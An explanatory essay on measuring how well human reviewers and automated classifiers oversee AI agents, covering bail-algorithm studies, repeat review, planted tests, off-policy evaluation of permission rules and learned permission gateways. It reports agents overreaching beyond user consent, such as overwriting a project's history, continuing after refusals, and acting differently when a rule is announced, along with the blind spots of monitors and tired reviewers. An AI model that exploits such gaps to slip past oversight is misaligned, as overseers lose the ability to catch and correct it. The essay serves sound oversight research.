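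Because of selective labels, nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. The researchers relied on the court's rotating shifts, which assign cases to judges almost at random. They took all the defendants below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had gone free, as the algorithm would have decided with that score as its cut-off. They repeated this for many scores and compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for being more lenient.

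About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of six percentage points, and the other 10% beat it. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points.

The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a judge's override rate didn't reliably show which group the judge was in. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more easily swayed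 by irrelevant events. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they released fewer people after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant accused of committing a serious felony while on pretrial release. The better judges showed no such pattern.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of them. The recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and the algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did.

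Both results could be right, because the studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they measure who is better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues also count the effect of the algorithm's cut-off, which was harsher than the judge's. A person who is worse than the system at ranking cases can still make better decisions if the system's cut-off is in the wrong place. The Wisconsin results clearly favour the judge only if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing one person who is then arrested for a new crime.

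If reviewers keep allowing refunds that exceed the limit in an agent's permission rules, they may have noticed something about particular customers or may just think the limit is too low. A company can test the second explanation by comparing the reviewers' choices with those of a simple rule that approves the same number of refunds. If the simple rule does as well, changing the limit is enough.

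### Comparing reviewers who see different cases

If a tenth of reviewers are much better than the rest, it makes sense to give their overrides more weight. Skill also seems fairly stable. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. A company that could identify its best reviewers might base new permission rules on their decisions and use the other reviewers' decisions mainly to find out who needs help.

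But comparing reviewers can be very misleading if they see different cases. Suppose two reviewers at the refund company, Ana and Ben, each catch 80% of wrongful claims and refuse 1% of honest ones. Ana handles suspicious claims, 10% of which are wrongful, while Ben handles routine claims, 1% of which are wrongful.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Claims denied | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Approved claims that were wrongful | 2.2% | 0.2% |

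Ana and Ben are equally good reviewers, but Ana appears both far too strict and far too careless because her work is harder. A company that trusted Ben's decisions more would be rewarding him for getting easier work.

Assigning some claims at random would make the comparison fair. Without the random assignment in the bail study, and with no assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Even with random assignment and an average of about 610 cases per judge, the researchers considered most individual estimates too imprecise to say reliably how a particular judge performed. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the evidence about the better judges suggestive because there were only 62 judges. Most teams reviewing agents have fewer reviewers and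 see fewer bad actions, so they should be slow to rank individuals.

Programmers who review only their own agents can still be compared if they all judge some of the same cases.

### Asking several people about the same action

In repeat review, more than one person judges the same action without seeing the others' answers. How often they agree is not a reliable measure of quality, because agreement can be high even if nobody is paying attention. Two people who each deny 3% of requests at random will agree about 94% of the time, because they both approve nearly everything.

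In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate reviewers' error rates from repeated judgements when nobody knows the right answers. Their method gives every reviewer a separate catch rate and false-denial rate. It assumes that once you know whether an action is good or bad, one reviewer's decision tells you nothing more about another's. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Make a first guess about each action, for example by majority vote.
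2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate each reviewer's s and f from them.
3. Use the error rates to calculate the probability that each action is bad, so that accurate reviewers count for more.
4. Estimate the error rates again from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

If reviewers can only approve or deny, estimating p and their error rates requires at least three reviewers. Two reviewers produce four combinations of answers, whose frequencies provide three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns (p and two error rates for each reviewer). Three reviewers provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. The analyst also has to assume that reviewers deny bad actions more often than good ones, because otherwise the data would fit equally well with the labels "good" and "bad" swapped.

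The value of having three reviewers depends on how accurate each one is. Suppose 10% of actions are bad, and each reviewer catches 60% of them and refuses 6% of the good ones, much like Yan's first group. If two of three reviewers deny an action, there is an 83% chance that it is bad. If only one does, the chance is 17%. Now suppose 8.6% of actions are bad, and each reviewer catches 13.6% of them and refuses 2% of the good ones. An action that all three approve still has a 6.1% chance of being bad, so using three reviewers instead of one would add very little reassurance.

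The independence assumption is also doubtful. In Anthropic's experiment, if testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, but they caught only six. Some commands were presumably harder for both. Human reviewers are even more likely to share blind spots, because they have often had the same training. With the Dawid and Skene method, as with De-Arteaga and colleagues' method, a habit that all reviewers share looks like accuracy.

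People aren't always consistent with themselves either. Before the simulated day, some of Yan's participants said the assistant should never take certain overreaching actions. When their own "ask" rules later sent them 56 of those actions to review, they approved 24. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a company that learned only from the approvals would miss what they had said earlier.

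### Planted tests

A planted test is a harmless case that the company inserts among the real ones, so it already knows the right answer and doesn't have to infer it from the reviewers, as repeat review does. Anthropic's swapped prompts worked this way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends such tests as direct evidence of weakening judgement and suggests that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

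A company can measure a reviewer's catch rate, s, by planting bad actions. To estimate the share of actions that are bad, p, it also needs a precise measure of the false-denial rate, f. With s at 13.6%, raising f from 1.5% to 2.5% cuts the estimate of p from 12.4% to 4.5%. Measuring a false-denial rate near 2% to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 actions known to be good.

Investigating a random sample of denials takes much less work. If reviewers deny 3% of actions and an expert finds that 40 out of 100 sampled denials were right, then reviewers correctly deny about 1.2% of all actions. If planted tests show that they catch 13.6% of bad actions, then about 8.8% of all actions are bad (1.2% / 0.136). With only 100 denials checked, sampling error leaves a range of roughly 7% to 11%. That is much narrower than the range of 0% to 22% from the denial rate alone, and a bigger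 sample would narrow it further.

The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the tests resemble real mistakes. If a company plants obvious disasters, it will learn little about whether reviewers notice an agent using the wrong customer's record. The company can draw realistic tests from its own incident log, with names and amounts changed. Tests also have to be rare and varied enough that reviewers don't learn to spot them. A reviewer who refuses anything that looks like a test may have a high measured catch rate and still miss real problems. The company should remove the planted cases before calculating its denial rate or training anything on the log.

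Giving 1,053 people one test each yields an average with a margin of about two percentage points either way, but a single test is almost no evidence about any one person. Even after 100 tests, the estimate for a reviewer who catches half of them has a margin of about ten points. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the results to assess performance, and that people may start adjusting their work to whatever is measured. For most teams, planted tests are probably better used to learn about the review process as a whole than to score individuals.

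### Redesigning review or automating it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight "degrades the overseer" because approving an agent's routine work gives people fewer chances to practise the skills they would need to notice a serious mistake. They see a low catch rate as nearly the opposite of a reason to take people out of the process. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. With agents, the same person often has to pursue their own goal, follow a long plan and judge technical steps that appear faster than anyone can read them.

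On this view, many missed errors result from poor design. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor them. Agents could present a finished batch of related changes instead of dozens of separate commands, and software could check anything that doesn't require judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and make sure nobody reviews an action they would benefit from approving.

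They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions partway through a plan. They partly accept a second objection, that better interfaces and explanations will solve the problem, but reply that no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long session or give a reviewer expertise they lack.

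The diagnosis fits the evidence from Claude Code fairly well. The decline within sessions looks like fatigue, and the much higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when they can see a whole piece of work. The proposed remedies are less certain. Some are new, and the rest come from research on automation and human-computer interaction. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the package on people supervising agents, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Reviewing plans also has a limit, because an agent may not follow its plan.

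The figures supporting automated review are firmer, at least for obvious dangers. But Anthropic designed its classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, so it should handle clearly dangerous commands best. In the company's March tests, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Someone had denied or flagged each of those 52 actions, so the test included no overreach that nobody had noticed.

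In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user is often the only person who knows what they meant. Anthropic says switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

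So it makes sense to let software stop the obvious dangers and save people's attention for questions about what the user wanted. Reviewers may even catch more dangerous actions when they are asked about fewer actions overall. Turan (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Oversight Has a Capacity* by modelling a reviewer who tires with each request. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose there are 100 sessions of 200 actions each, with 100 dangerous actions spread evenly among them. If reviewers see everything, they catch about 17% of the 25 dangerous actions among the first 50 prompts of each session and 5% of the other 75, for a total of about eight. If a filter instead sends them only 20 actions per session, and these include 80 of the 100 dangerous ones, they catch about 14.

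Fourteen out of 100 is still poor, so the changes that Mitchell and colleagues recommend are needed even with filtering. In Yan's second group, the model passed every overreaching action to a person, and people approved 46% of them. A company could use planted tests to compare its current approval screen with one that shows the user's original request beside the proposed action. The new screen would be worth keeping if reviewers caught more actions that the user hadn't authorised without refusing many more authorised ones.

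## Estimating a new policy's results from old logs

To compare two approval screens, a company has to build the second one and test it with reviewers. An override log seems to make comparing policies easier. The company could take last month's cases and estimate how they would have gone under a different policy, without exposing anyone to it. This is called off-policy evaluation, and researchers in medicine, advertising and online recommendation have developed standard formulas for it.

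The formulas work if the old policy sometimes did what the new one would do, and if the log contains everything that influenced both the old decisions and their outcomes. Override logs often meet neither condition. A company can still use them to answer some questions about a new policy, especially if it adds a small random audit.

### Three estimators

Each case in the log has a context x, an action a and an outcome r. For a coding agent, x might be the kind of task, a might be running the tests before committing code, and r might be 1 if the code survives and 0 if someone has to undo it. The logging policy, μ (mu), is the combination of agent, rules and reviewers that produced the log, and μ(a | x) is the probability that it took action a in context x. The target policy, π (pi), is the one the company is considering. The aim is to estimate V, the average outcome π would have produced on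 the same kind of cases.

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, describe three estimators. The outcome-model estimator relies on predictions:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a)

Here n is the number of logged cases, i indexes them, Σ means a sum, and r̂ (r-hat) is the outcome that a model predicts for action a in context xᵢ. The estimate is the average predicted outcome of the actions the new policy would take. Inaccurate predictions make the estimate inaccurate, and they are likely to be worst for actions the old policy seldom took, which may be the ones the new policy favours.

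Inverse propensity weighting uses only recorded outcomes:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ

The recorded action and outcome in case i are aᵢ and rᵢ. If the old policy took an action one time in 20 and the new policy always would, each recorded instance counts 20 times because it also represents the 19 similar cases in which the old policy did something else. The estimate is wrong if the old policy's probabilities are wrong, and erratic if they are small, because a few cases then determine the result.

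The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) }

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and adds the model's weighted errors on the actions the old policy took. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities used in the weights are right, but not necessarily if both are wrong. Large weights still make it erratic.

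Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how often code would survive if an agent always ran the tests. The log covers 1,000 coding sessions, half of them small tasks and half large. The agent ran the tests in 100 of the small tasks, and the code survived in 95 of those. It ran them in only five of the large tasks, and the code survived in three. The survival rate across all 105 tested sessions is 93.3%, but nearly all of these were small tasks. Small and large tasks are equally common in the log, so the analyst can adjust for size by averaging their survival rates, 95% and 60%, which gives 77.5%. The table shows each estimator's result with and without adjusting for task size.

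| Analyst allows for task size in | Outcome model | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither predictions nor probabilities | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Predictions only | 77.5% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Probabilities only | 93.3% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Even the 77.5% estimate is unreliable, because each of the five large tasks counts 100 times. One more success among them would have raised it to 87.5%. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 19, so the 1,000 sessions give an estimate roughly as precise as 19 sessions with an agent that always runs the tests. The company can calculate this number before looking at any outcomes, and *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) supports using it as an advance warning of unreliable estimates.

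### Raising the refund limit to $200

The manager's proposal to issue refunds of up to $200 automatically would affect 1,200 refund requests a month. Reviewers approved 1,180 of them, four of which turned out to be wrongful, and denied 20.

The new policy would issue all 1,200 refunds. If r is 1 for a wrongful refund and 0 otherwise, V is the share of refunds that are wrongful under that policy. An outcome model with no other information predicts the rate among approved refunds, which is 4 in 1,180, or 0.34%. Weighting counts each approved refund 1,200/1,180 times, so the four wrongful refunds become 4.07 out of 1,200, or 0.34%. The doubly robust estimate is also 0.34%.

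All three calculations assume that the 20 denied refunds were like the 1,180 approved ones, so their agreement doesn't support that assumption. It may be false, since reviewers presumably denied the 20 because something looked wrong. The true share of wrongful refunds could be anywhere from 4 in 1,200 (0.33%), if none of the 20 was wrongful, to 24 in 1,200 (2%), if all were. The upper figure is nearly six times the estimate.

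The manager doesn't need a better estimate. As calculated earlier, the change would save more on reviews than it could lose, even if all 20 denials were right. But a company whose decision depended on whether the share was 0.34% or 1% couldn't tell from this log.

### Auditing the automatic refunds

The company issued another 8,000 refunds without review and never checked them afterward. Suppose it now picks 160 of them (2%) at random, investigates each one thoroughly, and finds that two were wrongful. Every refund had a 2% chance of being picked, so each wrongful refund it finds represents 50, and the estimate for all 8,000 is 100 wrongful refunds.

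This is inverse propensity weighting again, but the company chooses the probabilities. A random number generator made the selection, so the company doesn't have to guess what reviewers were thinking. The probabilities can differ between refunds, as long as someone sets and records them beforehand. If the auditors pick refunds that look suspicious, nobody can tell how many others each one represents.

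But this estimate is imprecise because it multiplies only two wrongful refunds by 50. An exact 95% interval for 2 out of 160, calculated by the Clopper–Pearson method that Zhao and colleagues also use for agents, runs from 0.15% to 4.4%, or between 12 and 355 wrongful refunds among the 8,000. If the audit had found a third wrongful refund, the estimate would have been 150 instead of 100. If it had found none, the one-sided 95% upper limit would still have been about 148. Auditing 800 refunds and finding 10 wrongful ones would give the same estimate of 100, with a narrower interval of about 48 to 183.

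Before the audit, the company knew only that issuing all 10,000 refunds would have produced between 10 and 8,070 wrongful ones. The audit narrowed this to a still wide range of about 22 to 425, assuming the auditors judged each case correctly.

The audit also helps evaluate an extreme version of the colleague's proposal, reviewing every refund. Each review costs $5 and each refund is under $100, so reviewing them all would save money only if more than 5% were wrongful, even if the reviewers caught every wrongful one. The top of the interval is 4.4%, so reviewing all 8,000 would probably cost more than it saved. It could still make sense to review a particular group, such as refunds of $90 to $99 if dishonest customers aim just below the limit. Two wrongful refunds are too few to show where the rest are, so the colleague would need a larger audit of that group.

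### Why fixed rules destroy coverage

Dividing by μ only works if μ isn't zero, so Dudík and colleagues assume coverage, meaning that any action the new policy may take in a context had some chance of happening under the logging policy. Permission rules break this assumption by design, because a rule that blocks every deletion gives deletions a probability of zero.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, including 50 deletions. A rule blocks the deletions, the other 950 commands run, and two of them cause harm. The company wants to know what would happen if it dropped the rule. No deletion ran, so none contributes to the weighted sum, and the estimate is two harmful commands in 1,000, or 0.2%. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.2%, if no deletion would cause harm, to 5.2%, if all 50 would. An outcome model would produce a prediction for deletions, but it would have been trained only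 on other kinds of commands.

Another year of logs under the same rule wouldn't help. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail drastically when the logging policy involves no randomness. Its remedy, for ranked lists, uses the randomness in what people click. Agents have a comparable source of randomness because a language model usually samples its next action from several possibilities. This sampling gives the logs some coverage of the agent's own choices, such as which command it tries first, but no coverage of the commands a fixed rule forbids.

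A stricter policy is therefore much easier to evaluate than a looser one. Zhao and colleagues advise keeping logs under the most permissive safe rule and replaying stricter rules on them. The log has to record when any harm occurred, because a rule that stops a session at step 12 prevents harm at step 15 but not at step 8. Using 300 logged sessions, they could certify that harm under one stricter rule was at most 6.4%. Without the timing of harm, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%.

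*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, 2021) develops a cautious way to extrapolate beyond the fixed scoring rules that some courts use before trial. The method makes conservative changes and limits the probability that the new rule is worse than the old one. This seems reasonable for small changes, since the results of $105 refunds are some guide to the results of $95 refunds, but it is less convincing for a kind of action the agent has never carried out. When coverage is poor, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends reporting a range and not deploying the new policy until there are more data.

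### Knowledge missing from the log

The weights can also be wrong when the log appears to cover every action. In the earlier example of damaged phones, the log left out the internet photographs that led reviewers to deny 40 of 200 claims. Weighting can't account for something missing from the log, so it gives the same misleading estimate as the trained model, 0.6% instead of 20.5%.

Statisticians call it hidden confounding when something outside the log affects both the decision and the outcome. The standard estimators rely on the assumption that there is none. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives a medical example in which the data must capture all the information that clinicians use to choose a treatment. When this assumption fails, even an infinite amount of data may not reveal the effect of a different policy.

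If the log had included the photographs, the analyst would have found a coverage problem instead, because reviewers approved no claim with an internet photograph. The analyst would at least have known not to trust the 0.6%.

A company can also create hidden confounding by deleting columns from its logs. Suppose reviewers see 40 claims with suspicious photographs and approve 10, five of which are wrongful. They approve all 160 other claims, and none is wrongful. The new rule can't read photographs and would issue all 200 refunds. Reviewers approved a quarter of the suspicious claims, so each of the five wrongful refunds should count four times, giving 20 in 200, or 10%. An analyst who drops the photograph column because the new rule won't use it would get 5 in 170, or 2.9%. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) describes dropping such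 columns as common practice and shows that it generally biases the estimate. The probabilities in the denominator have to reflect everything the old decision-maker used, including information the new policy won't have.

No company can record everything a reviewer notices. Sensitivity analysis calculates how wrong the estimate could be if the missing information had a limited influence. Under the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, the missing information changes the odds of approval by at most a factor of Λ (lambda) in either direction for claims with the same recorded features. The limit Γ described earlier instead restricts how different the outcomes of hidden cases can be.

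The reviewer approved 1,180 of the 1,200 refunds between $100 and $200, so the odds of approval were 59 to 1. Each value of Λ implies a minimum chance of approval for a claim the reviewer knew something damning about.

| Λ | Lowest chance of approval | Highest wrongful share if the company issues all 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 0.34% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.39% |
| 59 | 50% | 0.67% |
| 300 | 16% | 2.0% |

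The lower end of the range stays at about 0.33% throughout. Setting Λ to 10 gives a narrow range, but it assumes that reviewers approve at least 86% of claims even when they have spotted a fake photograph, which is not credible. If reviewers approve almost everything by default and refuse firmly when something is wrong, Λ has to be very large, and the upper end of the range rises to the 2% that the company could have calculated without any model.

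*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) says that policymakers usually choose Λ from their prior beliefs, although a better reference is sometimes available. In a study of job training, the paper compares the model's range with bounds derived from randomly assigned eligibility. The refund company could similarly investigate a random sample of denied claims and check which values of Λ fit the results.

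### Tasks with many steps

A refund involves one decision, but an agent repairing a program may make dozens, each affecting the next. The weight for a whole session is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose that at each of ten steps the old policy had a 50% chance of doing what the new one always does. Each matching step has a weight of 2, so a session that matches the new policy at all ten steps has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Only about ten sessions in a log of 10,000 would match throughout.

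Hidden confounding also gets worse with more steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that if missing information may have influenced every decision, the range of estimates from a sensitivity analysis grows exponentially with the number of steps. In examples from intensive care and a trial for autistic children, the range became uninformative even when the limit on this hidden influence was only about 1.5. When the researchers allowed hidden influence on just one chosen decision, their conclusions held with limits above five.

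Better formulas can't always produce a reliable estimate from a long log. Jajoo (2026) proved this with a simple example in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*. An agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical. At each step it can continue or pass through a gate that puts it in a known corridor. The target policy never uses a gate, so its result depends entirely on which corridor the agent enters at the start, which the analyst doesn't know. The logging policy's choices depend partly on its earlier actions, but it gives every option at least a one-in-six chance at every step, so coverage looks good.

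Once the agent has used a gate, the rest of the session contains no information about the starting corridor. In sessions of 24 steps, only about one in 22,000 avoids the gates. Even the best possible estimator needs 143,982 logged sessions of this length to be right 90% of the time, compared with 43 for sessions of four steps. The number of sessions needed grows by about half with each extra step. If the analyst can run the target policy, seven sessions are enough at any length.

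Jajoo presents this as a worst case, and most agents' logs are probably more useful. But reviewers' interruptions can have a similar effect. If a reviewer redirects an agent halfway through a task, the rest of that session no longer shows how the agent would have finished alone. A company considering fewer interruptions can learn directly only from uninterrupted sessions, which may have involved easier tasks.

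One way to keep the weights from getting too large is to evaluate single turns instead of whole conversations. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this with logs from a health-coaching agent, covering seven users and 280 rated turns. They reduced each turn to two choices, whether to use a tool and whether to answer briefly or in detail, and estimated the old policy's probabilities from the log. They also capped every weight at 50, which makes estimates steadier but adds some bias.

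Always using a tool had the best combined score, 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. Never using one scored 0.044, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.198, so the two intervals overlap heavily. Always using a tool did slightly worse on the separate measures of objective results and user satisfaction, so its lead came from how the combined score weighted different users. It also appeared to do considerable harm to people with low health literacy and high self-confidence. These results are uncertain because there were only seven users, but they show how much an average can depend on choices made before calculating it.

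Another approach, proposed in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), is to train a model of the environment and let the new agent act inside it. This avoids multiplying weights, but the environment model is still an outcome model, and its simulation of a situation missing from the log is a guess.

### Rerunning what the log leaves open

With agents, researchers can sometimes get a more reliable estimate by restoring the computer to its state just before a disputed action and letting the agent continue under the new rule. Zhao and colleagues tried this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no real damage. They wanted to evaluate two rules that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try something else, with a second model scoring each command's risk. Their log held 7,200 sessions in which nothing had been refused, so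 it didn't show what the agent does after a refusal.

They decided in advance to approve a rule if harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%, using one-sided 95% bounds for both.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the rule would refuse something | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, after rerunning those sessions | 27.9% | 15.8% |
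| Harm when the rule actually ran | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision. If the researchers had assumed that each refusal ended the session, they would have estimated harm under the first rule at 24.45%, just below the limit, and made the wrong decision. The actual harm was higher because the agent kept going after the refusal.

With the log already collected, the reruns took 15% of the agent calls needed to run both rules live on all the sessions, and about half the calls needed for a smaller live test designed to reach both decisions reliably. The saved states took up 441 gigabytes. Reruns understated live harm in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Restoring files is also easier than restoring the outside world, since a company can't, for example, unsend an email to see how the customer would have reacted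 to a different one.

### Where randomisation is worth its cost

If a log lacks coverage, the company can add it to the next one by making certain decisions at random. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) works out which probabilities give the most accurate estimates. If the company knows nothing about the new policy or the likely outcomes, choosing uniformly at random protects best against the worst case, but it is very inefficient. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a logging policy that concentrated on promising options were as informative as 100,000 from uniform choice.

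When the company knows the new policy and has a good idea of the outcomes, the best probability for each action is proportional to how often the new policy would take it times the square root of its chance of producing the outcome of interest. The same square-root rule can divide up an audit. Suppose 6,000 of the automatic refunds are under $50 and the company guesses that 0.5% of them are wrongful, compared with 3% of the other 2,000. It should then check 88 of the refunds under $50 and 72 of the others, rather than 120 and 40. If the guesses are right, this reduces the standard error by about 9%, which is useful but matters less than choosing the audited refunds at random.

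A new permission rule usually does the same thing every time, and Douglas and colleagues find that the best log for evaluating such a policy comes from running it. Where that is too risky for every case, it makes sense to randomise only where the old and new policies disagree and a mistake would do little harm. The manager's proposal differs from current practice on only 20 refunds a month, the ones reviewers deny. Issuing a random 10% of all 1,200 refunds without review would include only about two of them. If the company flipped a coin after each denial and paid the claim on heads, it would get about ten outcomes, each with a weight of 2, for at most about $2,000. Investigating the denied claims without paying them might be cheaper still. Random payment is more useful for outcomes that can be observed only after payment, such as whether the customer comes back.

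This reasoning doesn't carry over to dangerous actions. Suppose reviewers deny 100 commands on a production database and the company runs five of them at random to gain coverage. Even if all five turned out harmless, the share of harmful commands could still be as high as 45%, on a one-sided 95% bound, and a single harmful one could have destroyed the database. The evidence is weak because harm is rare or the sample is tiny, and the company can strengthen it only by running more commands that a person has judged unsafe.

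The company can safely randomise which commands get extra scrutiny. It could send a random tenth of the commands that reviewers approve to an expert for a second check before they run. Each mistaken approval the expert finds would then count as ten in the estimate. This would delay some commands and take up the expert's time. The company could also run a random sample of denied commands on a disposable copy of the database. Neither step makes a harmful action more likely, and both give cases a known probability of selection, which is all the weighting formula requires.

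### Requiring a lower bound to beat the present policy

An estimate that favours the new policy may do so by luck, especially if the company tried several versions and kept the best. High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed in 2015, keeps the present policy unless there is strong evidence against it. The company uses one part of the log to design a candidate and another part to test it. On the test cases it calculates

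L = d − z s / √m

where d is the average estimated improvement over the present policy, s is the standard deviation of the improvement, m is the number of test cases, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. It adopts the candidate only if L is above zero.

Suppose a new refund rule seems to save $1.50 per refund, with a standard deviation of $20. With 400 test cases, L, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the average saving, is about −$0.15, so the company keeps the old rule. With 1,600 cases, L is $0.68 and the company switches. If it had tested five candidate rules, it would have to allow for the greater chance that one looked good by luck. A simple correction raises the critical value z from 1.645 to 2.33, which lowers L to $0.34. Since L is still above zero, the company would still switch.

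*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that suits permission rules well. The method uses part of the data to find the candidate policy that looks best and others that do nearly as well. Where these others disagree with the best one, the new policy can abstain and leave the case to the present policy, which for an agent could mean continuing to ask a reviewer. In simulations, the method wrongly replaced the present policy no more than 5% of the time, as intended. A simpler method did better with 500 cases or fewer, but with 1,000 or more, the abstention method found improvements more often and the improvements were larger.

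Other papers propose different kinds of caution. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes a method that copies the current policy wherever the log contains fewer than a set number of similar cases. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a method that tests mixtures of the old and new policies and picks the one with the highest lower bound. *CSPI-MT* (2024) focuses on thresholds, such as a refund limit, and reports detecting improvements more often than earlier methods at the same error rate.

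*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) points out that this safety guarantee describes our belief about a policy given the data, not the policy itself. The formula above also assumes that sample averages are reliable, but rare disasters make them unreliable. If one refund in 2,000 led to a $50,000 loss, the new rule would lose $25 per refund on average. Yet there is a 45% chance that 1,600 test cases would include no such loss, and the company would then adopt the rule. It would be safer to set a separate limit on serious harm, as Zhao and colleagues did, and to exclude from the change any action whose worst outcome the company couldn't accept.

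A lower bound can't correct a biased estimate either. If reviewers' unrecorded knowledge makes a new policy look better than it is, more data will only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. The test should use the bottom of the range from a sensitivity analysis, or the outcomes of a random audit.

### When the new policy changes behaviour

All these methods assume that the new policy would face the same kinds of cases as the old one, and that the same action in the same context would lead to the same outcome. A permission rule can make both assumptions false. For example, customers may submit more $199 claims, and reviewers may become more or less alert when they see fewer requests. The old log doesn't include these reactions because the rule was not yet in place.

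Agents can also respond to a new policy. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 400 tasks twice with a rule that stops risky sessions, first without telling the agent and then with the rule announced in its instructions. The rule stopped 153 sessions when unannounced, in line with the prediction from the log, and 181 when announced. Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 sessions in both runs. The researchers can't say whether the agent was anticipating the rule or responding to a different prompt, but in either case the prediction was wrong for the announced rule.

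Replacing the agent's model has a larger effect. Zhao and colleagues gave an old model and a new one the same inputs, and the old model reproduced all 99 logged sessions exactly while the new one reproduced none. A company that loosens a rule and upgrades the model in the same week therefore can't rely on last month's log for either change. It would do better to make the changes separately and try each on a small share of real cases before extending it.

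## Learning permission rules from past approvals

At the refund company, a manager proposed a new limit and the company tested it against the log. A permission system can also write its own rules by predicting from past decisions which actions a reviewer would approve, and no longer asking about them. This could spare users many interruptions, since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. But people also approve many unsafe actions, and a system trained on their approvals learns to allow those too. Once the system stops asking about an action, it no longer collects the decisions that could show its rule is wrong.

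### A gateway that estimates tolerance for risk

*Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) describes a gateway between an agent and its tools. For each action the agent proposes, the gateway receives the tool, its arguments, the file or system the action would affect, and context such as the task. It then allows the action, blocks it, or asks a person, and learns from the person's yes or no.

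The model assumes that people have a hidden tolerance f(x) for each combination x of action and context, and that

P(approve | x) = Φ(f(x))

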